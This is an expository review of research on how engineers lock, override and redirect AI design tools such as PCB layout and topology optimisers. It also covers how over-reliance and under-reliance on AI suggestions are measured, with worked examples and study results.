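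Locking the interfaces is a sensible precaution, but blueprints had little measured benefit on the engineering briefs. They raised the average share of requirements met by 0.3 percentage points for the GPT models and 3.9 for the Claude models. They helped the GPT models more on tasks that asked for a match to an existing shape, where the overlap between the two shapes' bounding boxes rose by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these figures measure the effect of the whole blueprint, not of interface locking alone.

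The agent can also edit the blueprint that locks a component. When a simulation reveals a fault, the agent revises the blueprint first and then the part. This keeps the two consistent, but a part can still match its blueprint after the agent has moved a bolt hole in both. To catch this, someone has to compare the part with the original blueprint or keep the bolt pattern in a file that the agent can't edit.

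### What to lock, and when

A lock is most useful when the engineer has information that the tool lacks. Interfaces are the clearest example. If a connector has to meet an opening in a case that another company is already making, a layout with the connector 5 mm to the left is useless, whatever its score. Quilter's guide recommends fixing connectors by hand, along with chips whose heat sinks must line up with something outside the board. The bolt holes of a shelf bracket are another example. Locking these positions early rules out only designs that would be unusable anyway.

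Certified parts are also good candidates for an early lock. If a radio module has already passed its regulatory tests, replacing it to save a dollar may mean paying for new tests and waiting for the results. Someone could instead add the cost of testing to the tool's objective, but a lock is quicker and doesn't require an accurate estimate of that cost.

Engineers can wait to lock incidental choices. An engineer may have no reason to prefer the small regulator except that it was in the first candidate. Locking it early has no benefit, and the earlier a lock is set, the more likely the requirements are to change afterward, which can make the lock more restrictive. The lock on controller A cost $1 under the original requirements and made the board impossible under the new ones.

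The order of locks matters too. Suppose the engineer chooses parts one at a time for the original sensor board, always locking the cheapest. Controller A comes first at $2, then the standard radio at $3. Together they need the large regulator, so the board costs $9 instead of $7, even though each choice looked good separately. The same thing can happen in Quilter if an engineer keeps the best-looking corner of each candidate and resubmits the rest, since the corners may leave awkward gaps between them. The engineer can check for this by doing a run from scratch every few rounds.

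Waiting too long to lock a part can waste a colleague's work, for example when a run replaces controller A with B without notice after the colleague has started writing software for A. A reasonable rule is to lock a part when someone else begins to depend on it, and to record the reason with the lock. Months later, the record lets the next engineer distinguish a lock that protects a certified radio from one that nobody remembers setting.

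A tool could also help people reconsider old locks by rerunning the search with one lock released at a time and showing any improvement in the design. Ten locks would require ten extra runs, which is easy when a run takes seconds but would be impractical for a part like the stent, where a single simulation took about two hours. The tool would also miss improvements that require releasing two locks together.

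### Do early locks cause fixation?

Designers often stay close to an early idea or example, a tendency known as fixation. Locking a component early could make this worse. Locking controller A hides half of the possible sensor boards, and an engineer who never sees a board with controller B has less reason to think of it. The smaller set of candidates leads to fixation only if the engineer keeps the lock after the reason for it has gone, or fails to consider alternatives they would otherwise have found.

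There seems to be no direct test of whether locking a component early makes designers settle on too few designs too soon. The Scout study comes closest, and its results slightly suggest otherwise. Twelve of the 18 designers described working linearly with Adobe XD, changing one design into the next, while only two described working that way with Scout. A few said Scout helped them avoid settling on a small number of designs too soon. But Swearngin and colleagues didn't compare designers who locked early with those who locked late, and Scout kept offering new layouts whatever the designers locked.

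The MolecularCanvas study suggests that people may be more willing to try bold changes, even to the core scaffold they would normally protect, when they know they can easily return to an earlier version. The tool keeps a branching history of earlier molecules, and seven of the 12 participants talked about returning to one and trying a different direction. Dong and colleagues drew this finding from interviews and observation, and they had no comparison group that used the same tool without the history.

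An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether locking a component early causes fixation. Two groups of engineers would get the same brief and the same tool, but one would lock a controller at the start and the other halfway through. Near the end, the researchers would change a requirement so that a different controller became clearly better. It would be evidence of fixation if the early group released the lock less often, or produced designs that were more alike even after releasing it. A third group could see throughout how much the lock was worsening the design, which would show whether that information is enough to make engineers release it.

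## Editing, rejecting and redirecting the tool's proposals

A lock protects the parts of a candidate design that an engineer wants to keep. To change the rest, the engineer has to override the tool, whether by clicking a bin icon or by abandoning the tool, or something in between. These options differ in effort and in how much of the engineer's decision carries over to the next run.

### Five ways to override a tool

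Dismissing a candidate design is the easiest response. It removes the design from the screen, and at most the tool records the rejection without the reason for it. The next run may therefore produce something very similar. For example, Scout's rule against repeats still allowed close copies.

To swap one part of a design in a circuit tool such as CELUS, the engineer picks another circuit for one block, but the next run may replace it unless the engineer also locks it. A bracket has no separate blocks, so some tools let the user mark an area instead. In *Sketch2Topo* (2026), the user paints over part of a drawing, and in *TopoStyle* (2026), they place a solid shape in the 3D model. Both programs optimise only inside the marked area. The rest of the bracket keeps its shape, but a stiffer or softer patch changes how the load travels through the whole part, so the engineer needs to test all of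 it again.

The engineer can also edit the geometry by hand, for example by thickening an arm that looks weak. This produces the shape they wanted, but the optimiser hasn't checked it. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such edits can make an optimised part perform worse. The edit is also easy to lose. Fusion builds its candidates from the loads, materials and preserved geometry, so if the engineer corrects a load and runs it again, the new brackets won't have the thicker arm. Quilter mostly avoids this problem because it treats the parts and traces on an uploaded board as fixed.

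Changing the requirements and rerunning takes longer, but a new load or a larger keep-out zone then applies to every later run until someone changes it. Anything the engineer didn't specify can still change, including the curve of an arm they liked. Some tools reduce the wait. In *ARCADE* (2025), an interactive app for topology optimisation, the user can change the boundary conditions, such as where the part is held, while the optimisation is running.

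Finally, the engineer can abandon the tool and design the part by hand. Later runs cannot undo that work, but the engineer loses the benefit of the tool's search, and the tool gets no information about what went wrong.

### When the optimiser leads

People can lose most of these options when an optimiser decides what to try next. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this with 40 novice designers, most of them master's students. Their task was to tune a method for touching distant objects in virtual reality. The virtual hand matches the real one until the real hand is a distance D from the shoulder, and then moves ahead of it:

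virtual distance = r + k(r − D)²,

where r is the real hand's distance from the shoulder. The designers had to set D, k, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact. Their two objectives were to help people reach targets quickly and to keep them from overshooting.

Half of the designers chose the settings themselves. For up to an hour, they could move sliders, try any setting immediately, and run a formal test of 36 targets whenever they wanted. A Bayesian optimiser chose 40 settings for the other half, the first ten at random. These designers had to run the formal test on every setting and couldn't reject or adjust any. At the end, they picked three designs from the Pareto front.

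| Average per designer | Designer-led | Optimiser-led |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a target with the final designs | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Overshoot with the final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time spent designing | 52 min | 78 min |
| Settings tried | 271 | 40 |
| Formal tests | 12.5 | 40 |
| Mental demand (weighted score) | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort (weighted score) | 24.9 | 13.7 |

The optimiser's designs were more accurate, and the small difference in speed was not statistically significant. The people it led reported less effort, even though they worked 50% longer. But they felt much less in charge of the process and felt much less ownership of the result. They were about as satisfied with and confident in their final designs as the other group.

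Some of the gain in accuracy may come from practice rather than better designs. Each designer tested their own final designs, and by then those in the optimiser group had reached for 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 in the designer-led group. The designer-led group also practised informally while moving the sliders, so the true difference in practice is unclear.

How the optimiser searches helps explain both the better designs and the weaker sense of control. It covered about 1.5 times as much of the design space, partly because it is designed to try settings whose results are hard to predict. Designers working alone tended to fine-tune what they had. One was unhappy with the result but didn't want to start again, because that "would be another long investment".

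However, an exploratory test can look like a mistake to the person who has to run it. Some designers thought the optimiser was "broken" when a new setting was worse than the last. One wanted the vibration to come closer to the moment of contact, but had no way to request this. Another resented spending time on a setting they knew wouldn't work. The designers were testing settings for the optimiser, but their own ideas had no effect on it. Two said the AI had taken the lead and should take responsibility for the design.

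### Sharing control with the optimiser

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* and added a mixed arrangement. In that version, the optimiser produces eight promising candidates. A language model then picks the one that best fits the designer's typed request, such as "prioritise speed", and explains the choice. The designer can also ignore the suggestion and move the sliders.

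The 18 participants, all with experience related to interface design, used each arrangement on a different web app. The optimiser alone again found the best designs, measured by how much of the range of possible results its Pareto front covered. The mixed version restored participants' sense of control to about the level they had when working alone, and 12 of the 18 preferred it. Its designs tended to be better than those people made alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

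One drawback of steering was that the language model didn't always pick the candidate that the optimiser rated as most useful to test. Requests could also only influence the choice among eight candidates, so one participant who asked for a score of at least 80 didn't get it. The researchers simulated the user tests with simple formulas that had a single peak for each objective, which suits an optimiser well but gives a designer's knowledge of real users little chance to help.

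A second study, with 12 new participants, compared typed requests with an earlier system by Mo and colleagues, in which designers mark "forbidden regions" that the optimiser must not explore. Typed requests took less mental effort, but forbidden regions gave people a stronger sense of control. The quality of the designs did not differ significantly. One participant trusted the forbidden regions more because "it was really listening to me". A typed request is much like a soft lock, and a forbidden region is much like a hard one. A designer can see a forbidden region on the screen and check that the optimiser stays out of it, but can't easily tell whether a typed request had any effect.

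### Marking a weak region

Engineers can also redirect a structural optimiser by marking the part that worries them. *Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (Ha and Carstensen, 2023) describes HiTop, an MIT program that runs 50 passes of ordinary topology optimisation, enough for a rough shape to appear, and then stops. If a strut looks too thin, the engineer draws an ellipse around it and sets a larger minimum thickness inside. The program then solves the problem again.

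The minimum thickness works through an extra step between the optimiser and the material. The optimiser gives each small element a control value between 0 and 1. The program averages the values within a radius r_min, with more weight on the nearest, and turns the average a into a density:

ρ = 1 − e^(−25a) + a × e^(−25).

An average of only 0.1 gives a density of 0.92, so wherever the optimiser places material, it creates a solid patch with a radius of about r_min. A larger r_min inside the ellipse prevents thin struts there.

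When the engineer sets a minimum thickness for a strut and reruns the optimiser, it may thicken the strut, merge it with a neighbour or remove it, and the engineer doesn't choose which. The second run starts from an even spread of material and keeps only the map of minimum thicknesses, so features the engineer liked elsewhere may change too. Ha and Carstensen tried continuing from the first shape, but the optimiser had already settled near a local minimum and usually couldn't leave it.

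Their main example was a short beam whose struts could buckle, or suddenly bow sideways under compression. In the table, the buckling load factor is the multiple of the applied load at which this happens, and lower compliance means a stiffer beam.

| | Ordinary optimisation | HiTop | Direct optimisation against buckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling load factor | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Compliance | 11.08 | 18.86 | 11.32 |

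HiTop roughly doubled the beam's buckling load in 20 minutes on a laptop, but left the beam 70% more compliant (less stiff) than the original. The direct method improved the buckling load about fivefold and made the beam only 2% more compliant, but it took 420 minutes, not counting any time to tune its settings.

Carstensen sees the tool as useful for small firms, or for making replacement parts in a war zone or disaster area with little computing power. She told MIT News that the researchers are "not looking to replace the seven-hour solution" from the direct method.

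In a second example, they rounded the inner corner of an L-shaped bracket to reduce the stress there. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's text gives 10.8%, but the peak stresses in its figures, 1.48 before and 1.11 after, imply 25%.

The researchers chose the regions themselves, on standard test problems. They acknowledge that the right region can be hard to find, especially in a complex part, and that a poor choice can make the design worse. They recommend showing the engineer the stresses or the buckling shape before asking for a decision. *HiTop 2.0* (Schiffer, Ha and Carstensen, 2023) later let the engineer also set a maximum thickness.

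A newer version by Ha and colleagues suggests the region. In their demonstration, the program took a tenth of a second to propose an ellipse around the longest strut of an L-shaped bracket, and the user spent 15 seconds adjusting it. The final part had a 39% higher buckling load, and the whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for ordinary optimisation.

The researchers trained what they call a model of human preferences on artificial selections that followed a fixed rule, such as always picking the longest strut. That rule worked here because the longest strut was under compression and buckled first. A long strut under tension wouldn't buckle this way, so thickening it could waste material. The researchers have left a formal comparison with existing methods for later.

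### Does a little control improve results?

People may want to change a tool's output even when their changes don't help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied this with a statistical model that predicted how high-school students would rank on a maths test. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants saw the same information about each student that the model used, and earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

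In the first study, with 288 people, some had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying on their own, and 32% of them chose the model. When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change. The share of people who chose the model was 47% when they could make no changes, 71% when they could make changes of up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People therefore chose the model nearly as often with a little control as with more. On average, they used only about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

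In both studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, mainly because fewer of them relied on their own. The third study helps separate the benefit of using the model from the effect of adjusting it. After a first round of forecasts, 818 people chose a method for the second. Their options included making either limited or unlimited changes to the model.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
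|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, so small changes neither clearly helped nor hurt. Unlimited changes made the forecasts worse. People had chosen these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the unchanged model also did better than unlimited changes in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random. The freedom to make changes therefore mainly increased acceptance, though it also improved results when it stopped people from relying on their own worse forecasts.

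Letting people make small changes to a tool's proposals is risky if the tool is bad. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the forecasts of an earlier participant who wasn't an expert. Letting them make small changes raised the share who used the forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the model's forecasts. A small slider on a bracket generator could similarly make engineers more willing to accept its brackets, whether or not the brackets are good.

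Engineers' changes may also be more valuable than these forecasters' changes, because the forecasters knew nothing about the students that the model didn't, while an engineer may know that a screwdriver has to fit behind the bracket. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large changes may help when people have important extra information. However, limiting the size of a change offers less protection in engineering, because moving a bolt hole by two millimetres can make a bracket useless, whereas moving a forecast by two percentiles adds at most two percentiles of error.

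### Why designers fail to redirect a generator

Designers may not know which form of override will fix a problem, even when every form is available. Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, asked trained designers to think aloud as they learned two AI tools. Seven used Fusion's generative design feature to make an engine bracket, and seven used SimuLearn, a research tool, to make a bicycle bottle holder from flat printed grids that bend when heated, with one person doing both tasks.

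The engine bracket was a familiar kind of job, and none of the seven called it too difficult. Yet only one produced a bracket that met both the shape and strength requirements, and five produced brackets that met neither.

Designers commonly made the mistake of expecting Fusion to divide a force between the bolt holes they had selected, when it applied the full force to each one. If they entered 12,000 for three holes, the bracket had to carry 36,000, so it came out bulky and stronger than necessary. One designer said "I hope it's being split evenly" and carried on. A designer who rejects a heavy bracket and runs the tool again will keep getting heavy brackets until they find the mistake in the load.

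Designers often couldn't trace a strange shape back to the setting that caused it, or tell whether a bump or a twist served a purpose or was a glitch. Some hesitated to correct the geometry by hand because they might upset a structure that the tool had optimised. Others accepted the tool's output, including one who saw that a bolt wouldn't fit in the space provided but kept the bracket because "this is what it gave me". When designers placed simple boxes to keep material out of an area, the generator sometimes ran it through the gaps between them. The designer of the one successful bracket complained of having to trick the software.

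The SimuLearn users more often abandoned the AI features. Only two of the seven used the tool's automatic and semi-automatic optimisers successfully at the first attempt. The others went back to adjusting the grids by hand, though they kept using its fast simulation to check the results. One gave up on the task after 151 minutes.

Those who did better had ways of finding the cause of a problem. Two tested extreme settings early to see what each one did. By sketching the forces on the bracket and explaining them to themselves, others realized they had fixed it in place so firmly that the loads had no effect. In later sessions, six new designers worked with an experienced user, who could suggest another way to express the same aim. For example, one guide suggested lengthening a keep-out zone so that a bolt could always get in.

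The study was small and most participants were students. All were new to the AI features, so experienced users would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Many participants wanted a tool they could talk to, which language-model tools now offer. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes one for topology optimisation, but cautions that adding a language panel doesn't show that an interface is understandable or efficient. A chat window wouldn't have helped the designer with the load unless the tool had prompted the designer to specify how to divide it.

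### How much correction remains

There are few commercial figures on how much work AI design tools leave for people, and the clearest comes from a company's demonstration of its own product. According to Quilter's *Physics-Driven AI That Automates PCB Layout*, a circuit-board layout that professionals had quoted at 428 hours took 38.5 hours of human cleanup with Quilter, or 91% less. The 428 hours is an estimate, and nobody appears to have laid out the same board by hand for comparison. The 38.5 hours covers only cleanup, so any time spent preparing the files and constraints would be extra.

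Quilter says most boards go through two to five rounds of review, adjustment and resubmission before the engineer is satisfied. It also recommends that engineers route the critical parts of complex boards themselves before handing over the rest. By the company's own count, the demonstration board needed about a working week of manual corrections.

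## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

To measure whether engineers correct the right things, researchers need to know which suggestions were good and what the engineers would have done without them. Measuring the time spent on corrections isn't enough, because an engineer can spend a week on a generated circuit board and still miss a serious fault or replace good routing with worse.

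In most experiments, participants therefore answer each question alone, see the AI's suggestion, and then give a final answer. For example, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and decided again. The patients were fictitious, so the researchers knew every correct answer.

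### Two error rates

Suppose an engineer sees 100 pairs of shelf brackets. In each pair, only one bracket can hold the required 500 newtons, and a tool suggests which one it is. Two rates describe the engineer's mistakes:

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

The tool is right about 70 pairs and wrong about 30. Two hypothetical engineers, Ana and Ben, give these final answers:

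| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Acceptance rate | 81% | 81% |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 37% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 0% |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 89 |

Ana and Ben have the same acceptance rate, but Ben's judgement is much better, so an acceptance rate alone is poor evidence of how well someone uses a tool. The meaning of the rate also depends on how accurate the tool is. If a new version were right about 95 of 100 pairs, anyone who still accepted 81% of its suggestions would reject at least 14 correct ones.

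Combining the two kinds of mistake in one score can also mislead. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But the higher score did not mean that people had become better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

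### Mistakes the person would have made anyway

Ana's 60% over-reliance rate includes pairs for which she had already chosen the wrong bracket before she saw the tool's suggestion. Suppose her first answers were as follows:

| Tool's suggestion | Ana's first answer | Pairs | Final answers matching the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as the tool | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Different | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong | Same as the tool | 10 | 10 |
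| Wrong | Different | 20 | 8 |

When Ana and the tool agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it or on her own judgement, so Von Felten and colleagues exclude those cases. In the remaining cases, Ana accepted 8 of 20 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 7 of 15 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 47%.

Researchers can restrict the acceptance rate in the same way. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. When their first prediction differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's 32% of the time. They switched more often when they were less confident in their first prediction (42%) than when they were more confident (23%). Ana's acceptance rate on this measure is 46% (16 out of 35) instead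 of 81%.

A third method divides each kind of mistake by all the initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists formulas of this kind. This method would put Ana's over-reliance at 8 out of 35, or 23%. The same behaviour can produce a rate of 60%, 40% or 23%, so comparing studies requires checking the denominator.

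The best measure depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many weak brackets will get past Ana should use the 60% rate, because a bracket is just as likely to break if she and the tool made the same mistake. A researcher studying how the tool changes people's minds should look only at disagreements.

Asking people for a first answer before they see the tool's suggestion has drawbacks too. It may make them think harder than they normally would, or make them reluctant to change their minds. It adds only moments when the task is to choose between two brackets, but could add hours when the task is to design one from scratch.

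### Better judgement or more caution

A lower over-reliance rate doesn't always mean better judgement. Suppose a third engineer, Cara, accepts 49 of the 70 right suggestions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is 30%, half of Ana's, but she rejects 21 right suggestions while Ana rejects only 7.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory for separating a person's ability to tell good from bad from the amount of evidence they require. The ability is

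d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 90% becomes 1.28. Ana's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, and Cara's is 0.52 − (−0.52), so both are about 1.0. Cara is no better than Ana at recognising a wrong suggestion. She is simply less willing to accept any suggestion.

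Cara's caution may still be worthwhile. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting advice more readily improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. How serious each mistake is also matters, since a company may be willing to reject several good brackets to keep one weak bracket from reaching a customer.

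### Why design is harder to score

All these calculations require each suggestion to be either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly used such measures on classification tasks with fixed answers, and that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recruited crowd workers. They say that AI tools that generate content may need different measures.

Design problems often have many acceptable answers. If twenty brackets would all hold a shelf, an engineer who rejects one and chooses another has not made a mistake, but a simple under-reliance rate would count the rejection as one. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes the same difficulty with essays, where a student has no single recommendation to accept or reject.

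Quality also has several dimensions, and the best design can depend on their weights, as with the sixteen drones. Rejecting a suggestion may therefore be under-reliance with one set of weights and a good decision with another.

People can also use part of a suggestion. An engineer might keep a bracket's curved arm but thicken its neck. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest recording which components a person accepts, or how much the final version differs from the AI's. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) applies the second approach to writing, scoring each finished text from 0 to 1 for the share that can be traced to the AI. One version of the score counts only nearly identical wording, while another also counts paraphrases.

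Welzel and Vincent (2026) argue in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that a single similarity score isn't enough, because a suggestion can influence wording, structure and tone separately. In their study of 47 people, they also compared the AI's suggestion with texts by people who hadn't seen it, which shows how much similarity to expect without any influence. Engineers would need the same baseline, since two brackets designed for the same loads and bolt holes will look somewhat alike. Even with a baseline, similarity doesn't measure how important a change is. Thickening a bracket's neck by two millimetres leaves the bracket nearly unchanged but may stop it from breaking.

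An error may appear only in testing or after months of use, but researchers can avoid the wait by planting errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed all the automatic checks the participants could run. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, but the share varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An over-reliance rate based on planted errors therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose.

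### Substitutes for a right answer

When there is no known correct answer, people's choices can be scored by simulated performance instead, as Xu and colleagues did with choices of drone. If someone chose a drone for a good reason that the simulation leaves out, the score doesn't reflect it.

Researchers can also give AI suggestions partial credit. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), an AI suggested the best target in five trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one. These suggestions scored 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so the AI's average accuracy was (5 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 0.75.

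For designs with a measurable objective, the score can be the distance from the best known design. Suppose the lightest known bracket that meets the requirements weighs 200 g, and the tool suggests one that weighs 230 g, or 15% more. An engineer who would otherwise have made a 250 g bracket should still accept the suggestion. An engineer who could have made a 210 g bracket ends up with one that is 20 g heavier by accepting, which is over-reliance.

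When a design task has several objectives, researchers can score a whole Pareto front by its hypervolume. For two objectives, this is the area of all results that at least one design on the front matches or beats. Niwa and colleagues divided each participant's hypervolume by the largest one obtained for the same app. A score of 1 therefore means the best result in the study for that app, though better designs may exist.

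If the suggestion is a single number, the weight of advice measures how far a person moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer).

An engineer who first chooses an arm thickness of 6 mm, sees a suggestion of 10 mm and settles on 9 mm has a weight of advice of 3/4. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 4/3.) The weight measures the tool's influence, but not whether 9 mm was a better choice than 6 mm.

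A more practical measure is whether people produce better designs with the tool than without it. But the average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Ana judged 75 pairs correctly both before and after she saw the tool's suggestions. The suggestions led her to correct eight wrong answers and to change eight right answers to wrong ones.

Researchers studying open-ended work usually have to compare different people or different tasks, because the same person can't do a task for the first time twice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether the person achieved their goal. They define over-reliance as using the AI and failing, and under-reliance as failing without it when using it would have led to success. This avoids marking each suggestion, but it can count failures unrelated to the AI as over-reliance. For example, a bracket may break because the engineer underestimated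 the load, a mistake they could have made without the AI.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Raees and Papangelis warn against using one as a measure of the other. An engineer may distrust a tool but accept its bracket design to meet a deadline, or trust the tool but design the bracket by hand because they enjoy it.

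Questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI and more willingness to rely on it were more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, but the answers could not be used to tell whether the advice was worth following.

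Confidence in the finished work can be just as misleading. Dissanayake and colleagues separately measured how well people thought they had checked the code, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the planted fault. People missed the fault 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they found the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

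### Reliance drills

Companies can also test people during their normal work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice to see whether staff notice. It compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, so the planted mistake has to be one the person could reasonably have avoided.

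In one medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important error, planted as a test. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks the email and flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant. An engineering firm could run a similar test by having its design tool occasionally make the neck of a bracket too thin, then blocking the file if an engineer tries to send it to the factory.

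Hunter and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose a mistake that matters but isn't too obvious.
2. Assess the risk, and use a separate training environment if a mistake could be catastrophic.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm, including stress among staff.
5. Help people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning and moving to training if they keep missing such mistakes.

They also recommend explaining each drill to staff afterwards, because people may otherwise become too suspicious of good advice or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor.

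An engineer who rejects every suggestion would pass every drill, so a company also needs to check how often people reject good designs. Rare drills give little information about any one person. If one suggestion in a thousand is a drill with a planted mistake, an engineer who reviews 20 suggestions a day would face about five drills a year. Someone who misses 40% of planted mistakes would still have an 8% chance of catching all five.

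The 2024 proposal includes a plan for a trial with about 150 medical students, but no results. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is weak evidence that drills help. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting three more, and the share of planted faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But everyone received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback.

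## What experiments with designers found about reliance on AI

A few experiments have tested how engineering students and professional designers rely on AI. Many of the AI aids were small models built for a single task, and some were only suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. Today's tools are far more capable, but the older results are still useful because they show how people's responses change with an AI's accuracy, and who gains or loses from its help.

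### Good advice that engineers ignored

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets. Most were students, and all had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. They could rotate each bracket, see how it bent under load and compare its performance on a graph. The screen also showed which bracket an AI supposedly preferred.

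The researchers had set the "AI" suggestions themselves. Over 30 pairs, the "AI" picked the better bracket 15 times and the worse one 6 times. In the other 9 pairs, the brackets ranked equally and the suggestion was arbitrary. For the first 33 people, the objectives were low weight and little bending. The other 57 had printing time as a third objective, and about half of them also saw an example of a similar bracket that the "AI" would have suggested. The table gives medians.

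| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better bracket when the AI suggested it | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the AI suggested the worse one | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Followed the AI when the brackets ranked equally | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Someone who always chose the better bracket would have followed 15 of the 21 suggestions that were clearly right or wrong. With two objectives, the typical participant followed 11 right suggestions and one wrong one, for an under-reliance rate of 27% and an over-reliance rate of 17%. The gap between the two rates is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for some pairs being harder than others. The swings in the second row are also smaller than they look, because with only six wrong suggestions, one extra mistake takes a person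 from 83% to 67%.

Some of the under-reliance may have been sound engineering. To rank the 381 brackets in their collection, the researchers found the Pareto front, removed it, and repeated this with the remaining brackets until all were ranked. A bracket from an earlier front counted as better, even if it bent more than the other bracket in the pair. Participants often turned down suggestions that were lighter but less stiff, and some put strength first because the part was for an aircraft, but these choices were scored as mistakes.

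Nandy and colleagues call the 78% figure over-reliance, but by their own ranking neither bracket was better, so following the AI did not lead to a worse choice. Still, one bracket was lighter and the other stiffer, and an arbitrary label usually determined which quality people chose. The label's effect disappeared with three objectives, perhaps because more people then decided which objective mattered most and stuck to it. However, the two experiments also used different people and brackets, and took place two years apart.

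Participants judged the AI's overall accuracy well. It was right 71% of the time when there was a better bracket, and their median estimates were 70%, 70% and 60% in the three groups. This didn't help them much, because knowing how often the AI is wrong doesn't show which suggestions are wrong. They chose the better bracket about 76% of the time overall, slightly more often than the AI did. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we don't know whether the AI improved their choices.

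### When the AI's accuracy changes without notice

How much a designer should rely on an AI depends partly on which is better at the task. In the bracket experiment, they were about equally good. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analyses an experiment in which one was much better than the other.

In that experiment, 100 mechanical engineering students worked on 30 truss problems. For each problem, they chose a change that might raise the truss's strength-to-weight ratio, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. They gained five points if the final change helped and lost five if it didn't. After the first 20 problems, the AI's accuracy changed without warning, falling from 80% to 20% for half of the students and rising from 20% to 80% for the other half.

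The students' own first choices on the first 20 problems would have scored about −35 on average, which means that roughly a third of them were right. The second row of this table shows the expected score for accepting every suggestion.

| Score over the first 20 problems | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own first choices | −36 | −34 |
| Accepting every suggestion | +60 | −60 |

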